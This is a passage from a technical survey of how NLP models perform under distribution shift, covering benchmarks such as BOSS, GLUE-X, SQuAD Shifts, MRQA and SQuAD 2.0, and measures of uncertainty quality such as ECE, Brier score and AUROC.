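The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, fell from 79.4% to an average of 70.4% on HuffPost and from 53.8% to an average of 45.9% on arXiv. In its worst year on each dataset, it scored 68.7% on HuffPost and 44.1% on arXiv. Both scores are less than two points below the average, so one unusual year does not explain the loss.

The arXiv set also includes concept shift, in which the correct label for a given title changes over time. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was at first a popular keyword in computer security and later became more common in machine learning.

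Wild-Time and WILDS include only datasets on which performance drops substantially, so, like BOSS, they can't show how common such drops are. Text from a later date doesn't always cause such a drop. For example, it didn't in the Amazon and Yelp splits that WILDS left out.

### Separate datasets for the same task

GLUE-X extends GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. Yang and colleagues kept GLUE's training data for eight tasks and added 15 OOD test datasets. For example, a sentiment model trained on SST-2 is tested on IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews. For RTE, the OOD sets include HANS, which tests whether a model treats shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from another.

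The models' average score fell by about 20% relative to its ID value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Model size predicted robustness poorly. ELECTRA-small, with about 13 million parameters, lost 20.2% of its score, and BERT-large, with 335 million, lost 21.0%.

Yang and colleagues also measured human performance on the OOD sets. Annotators received brief instructions and a few ID examples, then labelled 1,000 texts from each OOD dataset. Their average score was 80.1, which is 5.5 points above the best model's OOD score but 9.1 points below its ID score. Some of that model's 14.6-point drop may therefore come from harder texts or inconsistent labels.

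BOSS has harder OOD sets. For toxicity, it trains on Civil Comments, the collection from which the WILDS set also comes, and tests on three others:

- AdvCivil contains comments that a program altered to fool a toxicity model.
- Implicit Hate contains tweets, many of which express hatred without the usual keywords.
- ToxiGen contains subtly toxic text about 13 minority groups, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.

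The ID dataset for NLI is MNLI. The OOD datasets are ANLI, which is adversarial; ContractNLI, which uses legal texts; and WANLI, which contains examples that GPT-3 generated to imitate difficult patterns in MNLI.

A fine-tuned T5 scored 89.4% on MNLI but only 36.2% on ANLI, where guessing among three labels gives about 33%. It scored 37.1% on ContractNLI, which may be worse than giving every pair the same label. Two other models, T0-3B and T5-3B, scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI without any examples, most likely because each gave every pair the same label.

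Yuan and colleagues also tested large language models from 2023. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 46.8% on ANLI and 80.6% on AdvCivil, well above the fine-tuned T5. It did worse than T5 on the ID sets, with 68.8% on MNLI and 76.1% on Civil Comments. A larger fine-tuned T5, with 3 billion parameters, scored 46.0% on ANLI, so much of GPT-3.5-turbo's advantage there may come from size.

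### How OOD accuracy changes with ID accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested whether OOD accuracy rises predictably with ID accuracy, which would let researchers estimate one from the other. They varied model size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters, then plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy for each pair of datasets.

For sentiment and most of the toxicity pairs, the points lay close to a straight line:

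OOD accuracy ≈ m · (ID accuracy) + c

The slope m was positive but below 1, so a model that gains 10 points on the ID data might gain only 6 on the OOD data. Its OOD accuracy improves, but the gap between its ID and OOD accuracy widens. Yang and colleagues also found a linear relation in most of their classification tests.

For most of the NLI pairs, the relation was V-shaped. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn a shortcut, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment, and only later learn more of the real task. ANLI accuracy stays between about 28% and 38% throughout, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The V therefore shows models moving from below chance to slightly above it, and is weak evidence of how ANLI accuracy would change once a model could do the task well.

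Models that did better on the in-distribution (ID) data, Civil Comments, consistently did worse on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models with better ID performance relied more on shortcuts, which the alterations in AdvCivil removed.

Scores for prompted models suggest that label shift also contributes to the negative relation between accuracy on Civil Comments and accuracy on AdvCivil. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. We would expect roughly these scores if about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic, and T0-3B labeled nearly everything toxic while LLaMA-7B labeled nearly nothing toxic. If the proportions differ this much, a model that starts labeling fewer comments toxic tends to gain accuracy on Civil Comments and lose it on AdvCivil,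 even if its ability to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments stays the same. Reporting accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments would show how much of the negative relation remains.

### Training methods meant to improve robustness

Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with five methods meant to make models more robust:

- EDA adds training examples by making simple edits to existing ones.
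- FreeLB makes small adversarial changes to the model's internal representation of the words during training.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already finds easy.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards less extreme probabilities.
- A model ensemble combines the main model with one that captures known shortcuts.

None of the methods helped consistently. FreeLB did best, improving results on more than half of the BOSS datasets, but most gains were small. On sentiment analysis, it raised accuracy on SST from 75.2% to 76.7% but lowered it on SemEval from 49.9% to 47.9%. The ensemble raised accuracy on SemEval to 55.0%, but lowered it on Amazon, the in-distribution set, from 90.9% to 50.7%.

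The toxicity results need particular caution. FreeLB's largest gain there was on AdvCivil, from 57.5% with plain fine-tuning to 63.6%. But the June 2023 preprint also gives a second set of scores for plain fine-tuning, with 50.7% on AdvCivil, so the two baseline scores differ by more than FreeLB's gain. EDA's scores match those of plain fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four toxicity sets, which may be a copying error.

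Yao and colleagues likewise found that no method was consistently more robust than standard training. The clearest exception among their text results was on arXiv, where training on the years in order, with the most recent titles last, raised average OOD accuracy from 45.9% to 50.3%, recovering more than half of the drop. The same approach did not raise average accuracy on HuffPost. Both comparisons used small fine-tuned models from 2023 or earlier.

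### Requests with unknown intents

The test sets above mostly measure accuracy. Tran and colleagues assembled others to test whether a model's uncertainty estimates also indicate when it is likely to be wrong. For NLI, they trained models on MNLI and tested them on other MNLI genres and on HANS. For toxicity, they trained on comments by Wikipedia editors and tested on Civil Comments, with a separate test set of comments that mention identity groups. Larger models usually made better predictions under these shifts, but they were not consistently better or worse calibrated on HANS and the identity comments.

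They also built NaLUE, a dataset of more than 50,000 requests to chatbots, by combining and relabelling three existing datasets. Each request is labelled with its broad field, its domain and the user's intent. For example, "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats" is labelled FoodDelivery, Uber, Order. There are 18 fields, 77 domains and roughly 260 intents.

NaLUE comes with three shifted test sets. NaLUE-tail contains requests from 28 rare intents that the model does know. The other two contain out-of-scope requests, which no known intent fits:

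- Standard out-of-scope requests have nothing in common with the known labels, not even the broad field.
- Near out-of-scope requests come from known domains. Tran and colleagues made this set by holding out 20% of the intents in each domain.

To detect out-of-scope requests, the team used the entropy of the model's probabilities, averaged over the three parts of the label. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. An ordinary fine-tuned T5 had an AUROC of 0.987 on the standard requests and 0.877 on the near ones. This means that entropy was lower for the out-of-scope request than for the known request in about 1 in 77 comparisons on the standard set and 1 in 8 on the near set.

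Scores on the standard set are already close to the maximum, so the near set is more useful for comparing methods. Plex, the team's combination of methods, raised the score on the near set only to 0.890. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off and combines the results, reached 0.917.

Rare classes also affect the choice of measure. Tran and colleagues left the toxicity datasets out of their results for expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. If 10% of comments are toxic, a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every comment a 90% probability of being non-toxic.

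### A safety classifier in 2026

Baszta, developed at the company Billennium, is a classifier with 124 million parameters that checks Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its out-of-distribution test set, Gadzi Język, contains 520 harmful prompts phrased as instructions to a chatbot, whereas most of the training data consists of statements.

Górski and colleagues tried two common changes to training. One gave more weight to rare categories, and the other based the prediction on an average over all the text's tokens instead of a single special token. The table gives macro F1, which is the unweighted average of the five categories' F1 scores, and two measures of calibration error, ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both calibration measures.

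| Version | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | OOD ECE | OOD Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9111 | 0.699 | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.9138 | 0.606 | 0.109 | 0.093 |

Both changes slightly raised the in-distribution score but lowered the out-of-distribution score and worsened calibration. Anyone choosing by in-distribution score alone would have picked the version with the lowest out-of-distribution score.

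The evidence for a general conflict between the two scores is weak, however. The 95% interval for the original version's OOD macro F1 is 0.493 to 0.797, which includes the scores of both alternatives. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, so a few predictions can change the average a lot. Górski and colleagues also used Gadzi Język to select the original version, which favours it in this comparison. On four other Polish benchmarks, they found that the differences between the three versions were within noise.

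Gadzi Język also contains almost no safe text, and 505 of its prompts are labeled as crime. When the team tuned the classifier's decision thresholds on part of this set, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Tuning on more balanced data cut false alarms on safe text to 5.5%, but OOD macro F1 fell to 0.496. Measuring this trade-off requires a test set that includes safe text as well as harmful prompts.

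Górski and colleagues then checked their benchmarks for contamination by searching Baszta's training data for exact matches to test items, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, because PL-Guard's test set had been included as an ordinary source. Baszta's F1 score for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, which they excluded as memorisation.

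The same search found no copies of the Gadzi Język prompts. But the team had written synthetic training prompts in the same commanding style after noticing that most of its training data lacked it. This overlap in style, which an exact-match search can't detect, makes Gadzi Język a less independent test of how Baszta handles an unfamiliar style.

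## Test sets for question answering

Most shift tests for extractive question answering use SQuAD as the in-distribution (ID) dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read Wikipedia paragraphs, write up to five questions about each and highlight the answers in the text. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph, which makes it harder to find an answer by matching words alone. The dataset has 107,785 questions about 536 articles, roughly 40 times as many questions as MCTest, an earlier hand-made dataset.

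SQuAD is large enough to train a neural network, and its answers are easy to score because each is a span of the passage. Teams entering its public leaderboard, which used a secret test set, had to upload their models to a shared platform, so other researchers could later run the same models on new test sets. Yuan and colleagues chose SQuAD for BOSS because it was the largest of their Wikipedia-based candidates and they considered Wikipedia the broadest source of knowledge.

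### Exact match and F1

Exact match is the percentage of a model's answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

- precision = shared words / words in the model's answer
- recall = shared words / words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so the reference has four words, and the model's answer has two of them. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 · 1 · 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The exact-match score is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the model gets its highest score against any of them. The dataset's F1 is the average over questions, usually multiplied by 100.

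The two monsoon answers come from SQuAD's crowdworkers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others', they got 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1, and most of the disagreement was about inessential words like these. A model trained on SQuAD can learn how much detail SQuAD answers usually include. If the answers in another dataset usually include more or less detail, the model can lose points there even when it finds the right fact.

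### Rebuilding SQuAD on other texts

By 2020, researchers had spent nearly four years improving their scores on the same SQuAD test set. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, investigated whether the models had become overfitted to that test set and whether they could handle other kinds of text. They repeated SQuAD's collection process on four sources:

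- Wikipedia: 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD drew on, as they read around June 2016, when SQuAD came out (7,938 questions).
- The New York Times: articles from 2015 (10,065 questions).
- Reddit: posts from January 2016 (9,803 questions).
- Amazon: reviews of home and kitchen products (9,885 questions).

The team matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and used the original code where it could. It kept the same instructions, worker requirements and time per task, and adjusted the pay only for inflation. The original crowdsourcing platform had closed, so the team instead hired workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It also gave each worker at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

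Let L be a model's average error, S the old test set, S′ a new one, and D and D′ the distributions that they come from. The difference between the two results has three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of overfitting to the old test set, the second is the effect of the distribution shift, and the third is random variation from drawing the new sample. The third is small here, since the 95% interval for a model's F1 on the new Wikipedia set was about ±0.6 points. That set comes from almost the same distribution as the old one, so any large drop in F1 on it would point to overfitting.

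Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 leaderboard models on the new sets. On new Wikipedia articles, F1 differed from the old score by only 1.5 points on average. New scores rose with old scores in close to a straight line, whereas overfitting should have made them level off. The best models lost slightly more than weak ones, which might suggest mild overfitting. But human readers also lost 2.7 points, the same as the best model, so the new questions are probably just a little harder.

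The models' scores fell more on the other texts. The average drop from the original test set was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| Reader | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon | Drop on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
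| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

The human readers were members of the research team, who practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. Their scores fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. They also fell by 2.7 on new Wikipedia articles, so the change of text hardly affected the readers' scores. After subtracting the loss on new Wikipedia articles, the average model still lost about 12.5 points on Reddit and 16 on Amazon.

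Practice affects such a human baseline. *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, using a different method, while Miller and colleagues measured 95.1. If the lower figure were the baseline, the best models would appear to outperform humans even on the Amazon test set.

### Why a fixed process isolates the change of text

In the rebuilt sets, similar workers wrote questions under the same instructions about passages of the same length, so the main remaining difference is the source of the text. The new Wikipedia set also serves as a control, because if the change of platform had lowered scores, it would have lowered them there too.

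The text can still affect the questions people ask about it. Questions about Amazon passages more often had adjective phrases as answers. In samples of 192 questions from each set, matching the question's wording to the passage required outside knowledge for 8% of SQuAD questions, 20% of Reddit questions and 19% of Amazon questions.

Miller and colleagues checked whether such differences explain the drops. They calculated each model's F1 for every type of answer in SQuAD, then reweighted these scores to match the mix of types in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, against the 14.0 observed. Reweighting by sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing faulty questions and answers from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1. The drops were smaller on questions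 on which all annotators agreed, so ambiguity may contribute, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

OOD scores rose roughly linearly with ID scores, as on BOSS's sentiment data. The slope was below 1 on the BOSS classification tasks, but here it was 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon, so better models had smaller drops. This is partly due to the scale, because a model near 100 on SQuAD has little room to gain there. On a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100, all the slopes fall below 1.

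Individual models can depart from the line. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points but about 40 exact-match points on the New York Times, while the related XLNet-123 did not drop as much. Many of XLNet's answers must have overlapped with the correct ones without matching them exactly. Converting unusual characters and punctuation to standard ones did not fix the problem.

By 2023, the rebuilt sets, called SQuAD Shifts above, had become much easier for models. Yuan and colleagues left them out of BOSS because their T5 model scored 89.02 on them, close to its 93.14 on SQuAD. Their copy had 29,753 questions, exactly the total for the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets. BERT-Large, with a similar SQuAD score, had lost an average of about 8.5 points on those three sets, roughly twice as much as T5.

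### Testing on existing datasets: MRQA 2019

Testing on existing datasets takes less work than building new ones, but existing datasets differ in several ways at once. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) used 18 of them in a competition, the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*. Teams trained their systems on six datasets, including SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 12. The organisers released development data for six of those 12 and kept the identity of the other six secret.

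The organisers converted every dataset to one format. Each answer had to appear as a span of the passage, and they cut passages to the first 800 tokens. They left out unanswerable questions and removed the options from multiple-choice questions. Removing the options can make a question ambiguous, since the passage may contain another correct answer that was not among them.

The table covers the six test datasets that came with development data. The last column shows the F1 score of the winning system, Baidu's D-Net.

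| Test set | Passages | Questions | Average passage length (tokens) | D-Net F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | made from templates | 30 | 89.0 |
| BioASQ | science articles | by domain experts | 248 | 75.3 |
| TextbookQA | school textbooks | by domain experts | 657 | 67.6 |
| DuoRC | film plots | by crowdworkers | 681 | 66.6 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | by crowdworkers, on quantities | 243 | 61.5 |
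| RACE | English exams in China | by domain experts | 349 | 53.5 |

RelationExtraction and DROP both use Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, but D-Net's scores on them differ by 27.5 points, so the source of the text can't explain the difference. DROP's questions require reasoning about quantities, while RelationExtraction's come from a small set of templates and are paired with very short passages. DuoRC also changes the relation between question and passage, because one group of workers wrote questions from a film's Wikipedia summary and another group found the answers in a separate summary from IMDb.

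D-Net averaged 84.1 on development questions from the six training datasets and 72.5 on the 12 test datasets. The organisers' baseline, based on BERT-Large, scored 76.3 and 61.8. Systems that did well on the training datasets generally also did well on the test datasets. The three best systems all used XLNet, which was newer than BERT.

To see whether a little familiarity with the test data would help, Fisch and colleagues also trained the BERT-Large baseline further on each dataset's development questions (about 1,500 for most datasets) and tested it on the same dataset. Its average score rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net only on RelationExtraction. The baseline's low scores therefore seem to come partly from a weaker model or harder questions, though 1,500 examples may be too few to learn all of a dataset's peculiarities.

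Miller and colleagues ran several MRQA systems on their rebuilt test sets to see whether training on six datasets improves robustness. One system, Apple's Delphi, beat every SQuAD-trained model on Reddit and Amazon, and scored well above what would be expected from its SQuAD score. But many of the others were little or no more robust, and all remained well below humans.

### Effective robustness across 350 models

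*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) combined both kinds of test set. It evaluated more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets: SQuAD, the four rebuilt sets and 11 datasets from MRQA.

A model that is better on SQuAD is usually better elsewhere too, so a high OOD score alone doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with shift. The team therefore used effective robustness, the amount by which a model's OOD score exceeds the score expected from its ID score:

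effective robustness = OOD F1 − β(ID F1)

Here β is the trend among models fine-tuned in the standard way on all of SQuAD's training data. For example, if these models usually score 55 on the other datasets when they score 80 on SQuAD, a model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 62 on the others has an effective robustness of 7 points.

Neither the model's design nor its size made a clear difference to effective robustness. Methods that train only a few of a model's parameters did not help either. The robustness methods FreeLB and RXF brought no noticeable improvement, although FreeLB did best in BOSS's comparison.

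Effective robustness did depend on how the team adapted a model to the task. Models that received only a prompt, with or without solved examples, were clearly above the trend. Models trained on a few examples to write the answer, instead of marking its start and end, were above it by less. For GPT-type models, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

The best model prompted with solved examples was about as accurate on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, but scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Its smaller gap therefore came from a lower SQuAD score rather than better answers on the other datasets. SQuAD is also not really in-distribution for a model that wasn't trained on it. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model the dataset's conventions, such as how long answers should be, which raises its SQuAD score without helping much on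 other datasets.

Results also varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. On the new Wikipedia set, all models did nearly as well as on SQuAD. For fine-tuned models, gains on SQuAD brought only small gains on SearchQA. Prompted models lost their advantage on SearchQA, except for the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B.

### BOSS results for question answering

BOSS also uses SQuAD as its ID dataset. Its OOD datasets are AdversarialQA (called AdvQA above); NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles; and SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google results. The F1 scores in the table are from 2023.

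| Model | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 93.14 | 51.19 | 63.77 | 37.47 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 94.38 | 57.48 | 66.40 | 34.75 |
| LLaMA-7B, prompt only | 58.98 | 30.22 | 40.78 | 45.80 |
| text-davinci-003, prompt only | 83.68 | 55.50 | 54.78 | 63.74 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompt only | 81.21 | 50.49 | 47.68 | 64.38 |

The fine-tuned T5 lost 42 points on AdversarialQA, 29 on NewsQA and 56 on SearchQA. AdversarialQA is hard because of its questions. NewsQA's questions are also unusual, because their writers had seen only an article's headline and summary. Miller and colleagues report that human F1 is about 10 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, so part of T5's drop on NewsQA probably reflects harder or less clear questions.

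SearchQA was the hardest set for both T5 models, but all three prompted models did better on it than on NewsQA. LLaMA-7B scored 34 points below the smaller T5 on SQuAD but beat it on SearchQA. This is likely because large models already store many quiz answers and depend less on the snippets. The questions may also have been in their pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues warn that it is unclear which of these datasets are OOD for large language models.

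Another result suggests that answer style causes some of the loss. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 50.37 on NewsQA with solved examples from SQuAD in the prompt, and 56.63 with examples from NewsQA's own training data. The model can't learn much about the news from a few examples, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that they show it the dataset's usual length and question style.

### The two-part line

For question answering, Yuan and colleagues found that a line with one bend fits the relation between ID and OOD scores. If t is the SQuAD score at the bend, then

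- below t: OOD F1 ≈ a + m₁ · (ID F1)
- above t: OOD F1 ≈ a + m₁ · t + m₂ · (ID F1 − t)

Both slopes are positive, and m₂ is larger than m₁. For example, if t is 80, m₁ is 0.2 and m₂ is 1.5, raising the SQuAD score from 60 to 70 adds 2 points on the OOD set, while raising it from 80 to 90 adds 15. The bend was sharpest for SearchQA and mildest for NewsQA.

Yuan and colleagues explain the bend much as they explain the V-shape in NLI, saying that models learn shortcuts first and more of the general task later. The scoring scale may also account for some of the bend. As a model approaches the maximum score on SQuAD, each further point removes a larger share of its remaining errors, so OOD scores can appear to rise faster even if the model improves steadily.

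Awadalla and colleagues plotted scores on a logit scale, which reduces this effect, and still found a bend on DROP, where scores began to rise quickly once models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. Their plot combines models trained on few examples with models trained on the full set, so this difference could also contribute to the bend. In either case, a line fitted to weak models would underestimate the OOD scores of strong ones.

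A rising OOD score also does not prove that a model has stopped relying on shortcuts, because two question-answering datasets may share the same shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examines this problem.

### Questions without an answer

In all the tests so far, the passage is assumed to contain the answer. A model trained only on SQuAD can therefore pick the span that best fits the question without checking whether it is correct. Questions that the passage doesn't answer are a semantic shift for such a model, because the correct response, "no answer", never appeared in its training data.

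Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that were relevant to a paragraph but impossible to answer from it, and to make sure the paragraph contained something of the type the question called for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph does not name the treaty, but the name of the 1940 act looks like a possible answer.

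On SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks and any other response earns none. The best model in the SQuAD 2.0 paper had an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where humans scored 89.5. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains would score 48.9.

The plausible wrong answers make the questions hard. When models answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the ones the crowdworkers had planted. The team also made unanswerable questions automatically, by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article or by swapping names, numbers and words in it. The best scores on these two sets were 83.0 and 89.6, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. The automatic questions are easier, much as far-OOD data is easier than near-OOD data, and testing on easy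 questions can make a model look more reliable than it is.

The models in these experiments had also trained on unanswerable questions, including 43,498 in SQuAD 2.0's own training set. The test set was therefore in-distribution, and the score of 66.3 measures difficulty more than shift. To test the shift, researchers have to train on the original SQuAD and keep the unanswerable questions for testing. The labels also contain some noise, since Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7% could be answered.

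Models soon scored higher on SQuAD 2.0. The survey *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) lists an F1 of 83 for a later BERT-based system trained on extra unanswerable questions that another model generated.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Unanswerable questions remained difficult for much larger models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models, released by mid-2025, on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of most such training. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, increased abstention but did not solve the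 problem.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A confidence score computed from a model's internal state might therefore identify questions that the model should decline but answers anyway.

*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) replaces passages in reading-comprehension tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. These edits are more varied than rule-based ones, and people made them for their own reasons. Training on altered passages generally makes models more robust to such edits, but can lower their scores on the original passages. The method works only for datasets based on Wikipedia, so it can't simulate a shift to Reddit posts or product reviews.

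With large language models, researchers can no longer safely assume that SQuAD is the training distribution and everything else is OOD. Seegmiller and Preum therefore compare groups of real user prompts instead of pairs of datasets like those in BOSS. Yuan and colleagues argue that only a shift in time is certain for these models, and recommend testing on data released after a model's training data ends.

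A benchmark that researchers can keep updating with new text meets that condition for longer. *Beyond Facts* (2026) introduces one, Text2DistBench, which tests whether a model can infer from a body of text how common different things are, separately and in combination. Language models did far better than random guessing, but their performance varied widely between types of distribution. That variation reflects how hard the questions are and does not measure a drop in performance from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data.

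## Choosing a measure of uncertainty quality

Each answer i that a model gives on a test set has a confidence cᵢ and a result rᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every measure in this section compares the confidences with the results. The measures can rank the same models differently, so the choice between them depends on how people will use the confidence.

### The formulas and the decisions they serve

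To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, use the formula

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of answers in that bin that are right and conf(b) is their average confidence. ECE suits applications that use the confidence as the probability that an answer is right. For example, a company might approve a request automatically only if the probability of a mistake times its cost is below some limit. The company would underestimate that product if answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right only 60% of the time.

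The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) score each answer separately:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ [rᵢ · ln cᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) · ln(1 − cᵢ)]

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. They reward both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they suit comparisons between methods whose later use is undecided. Ovadia and colleagues calculate both scores from the probabilities of all the classes. Using only the confidence in the chosen answer gives different numbers, so a reader has to check which version a paper reports.

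AUROC uses only the order of the confidences:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

Here c_right and c_wrong are the confidences of a random right answer and a random wrong one. AUROC suits a team that can check some of a model's answers by hand and wants to start with the most doubtful. (Researchers also use AUROC to measure whether a score separates ID from OOD inputs, a different goal that can conflict with calibration.)

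Some systems may decline to answer. If a model answers only when its confidence is at least t, two quantities matter:

- coverage(t) = answers with cᵢ ≥ t / all inputs
- risk(t) = wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ t / answers with cᵢ ≥ t

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports the area under this curve and the coverage at a fixed accuracy, such as the largest share of questions a model can answer while staying 80% accurate. The area is useful for comparing methods, while an operator who already knows what error rate is acceptable can use coverage at a fixed accuracy. The prediction rejection ratio rescales a similar area so that rejecting predictions in a random order scores 0 and rejecting them in a perfect order scores 1.

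### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models are each right on 6 of 10 shifted inputs.

- Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9.
- Model B gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and two of them are right.
- Model C gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
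|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0% |

Model B's ECE is 0.5 · |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Its 6 right and 4 wrong answers form 6 · 4 = 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

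Model C has a perfect ECE, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. With Model B, they can keep only the answers with a confidence of 0.9, which leaves five answers, four of them right.

*JUCAL* (2026) notes that any classifier can reach an ECE of zero by making constant forecasts, as Model C does, but that a very high ECE still indicates inaccurate confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies recalibration across domains, reports the Brier score and log loss (NLL) as its main results and ECE as secondary, so that constant forecasts don't look good.

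The Brier score splits into three parts, which show why Model B beats Model C:

Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy. With 60% of answers right, it is 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. Reliability, or calibration error, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Model C has no resolution and no calibration error, so it scores 0.24. Resolution lowers Model B's score by 0.04 and calibration error raises it by 0.025, which gives 0.225. Model A has no resolution, and its calibration error raises its score by 0.09 to 0.33.

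AUROC doesn't distinguish Model A from Model C, although A is badly overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raising every confidence by the same amount never changes AUROC, and argues that this makes the measure less useful for deployment. The objection is fair when people act on the confidence value itself, but not when they only need to know which answers to check first.

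### How a shift changes the scores

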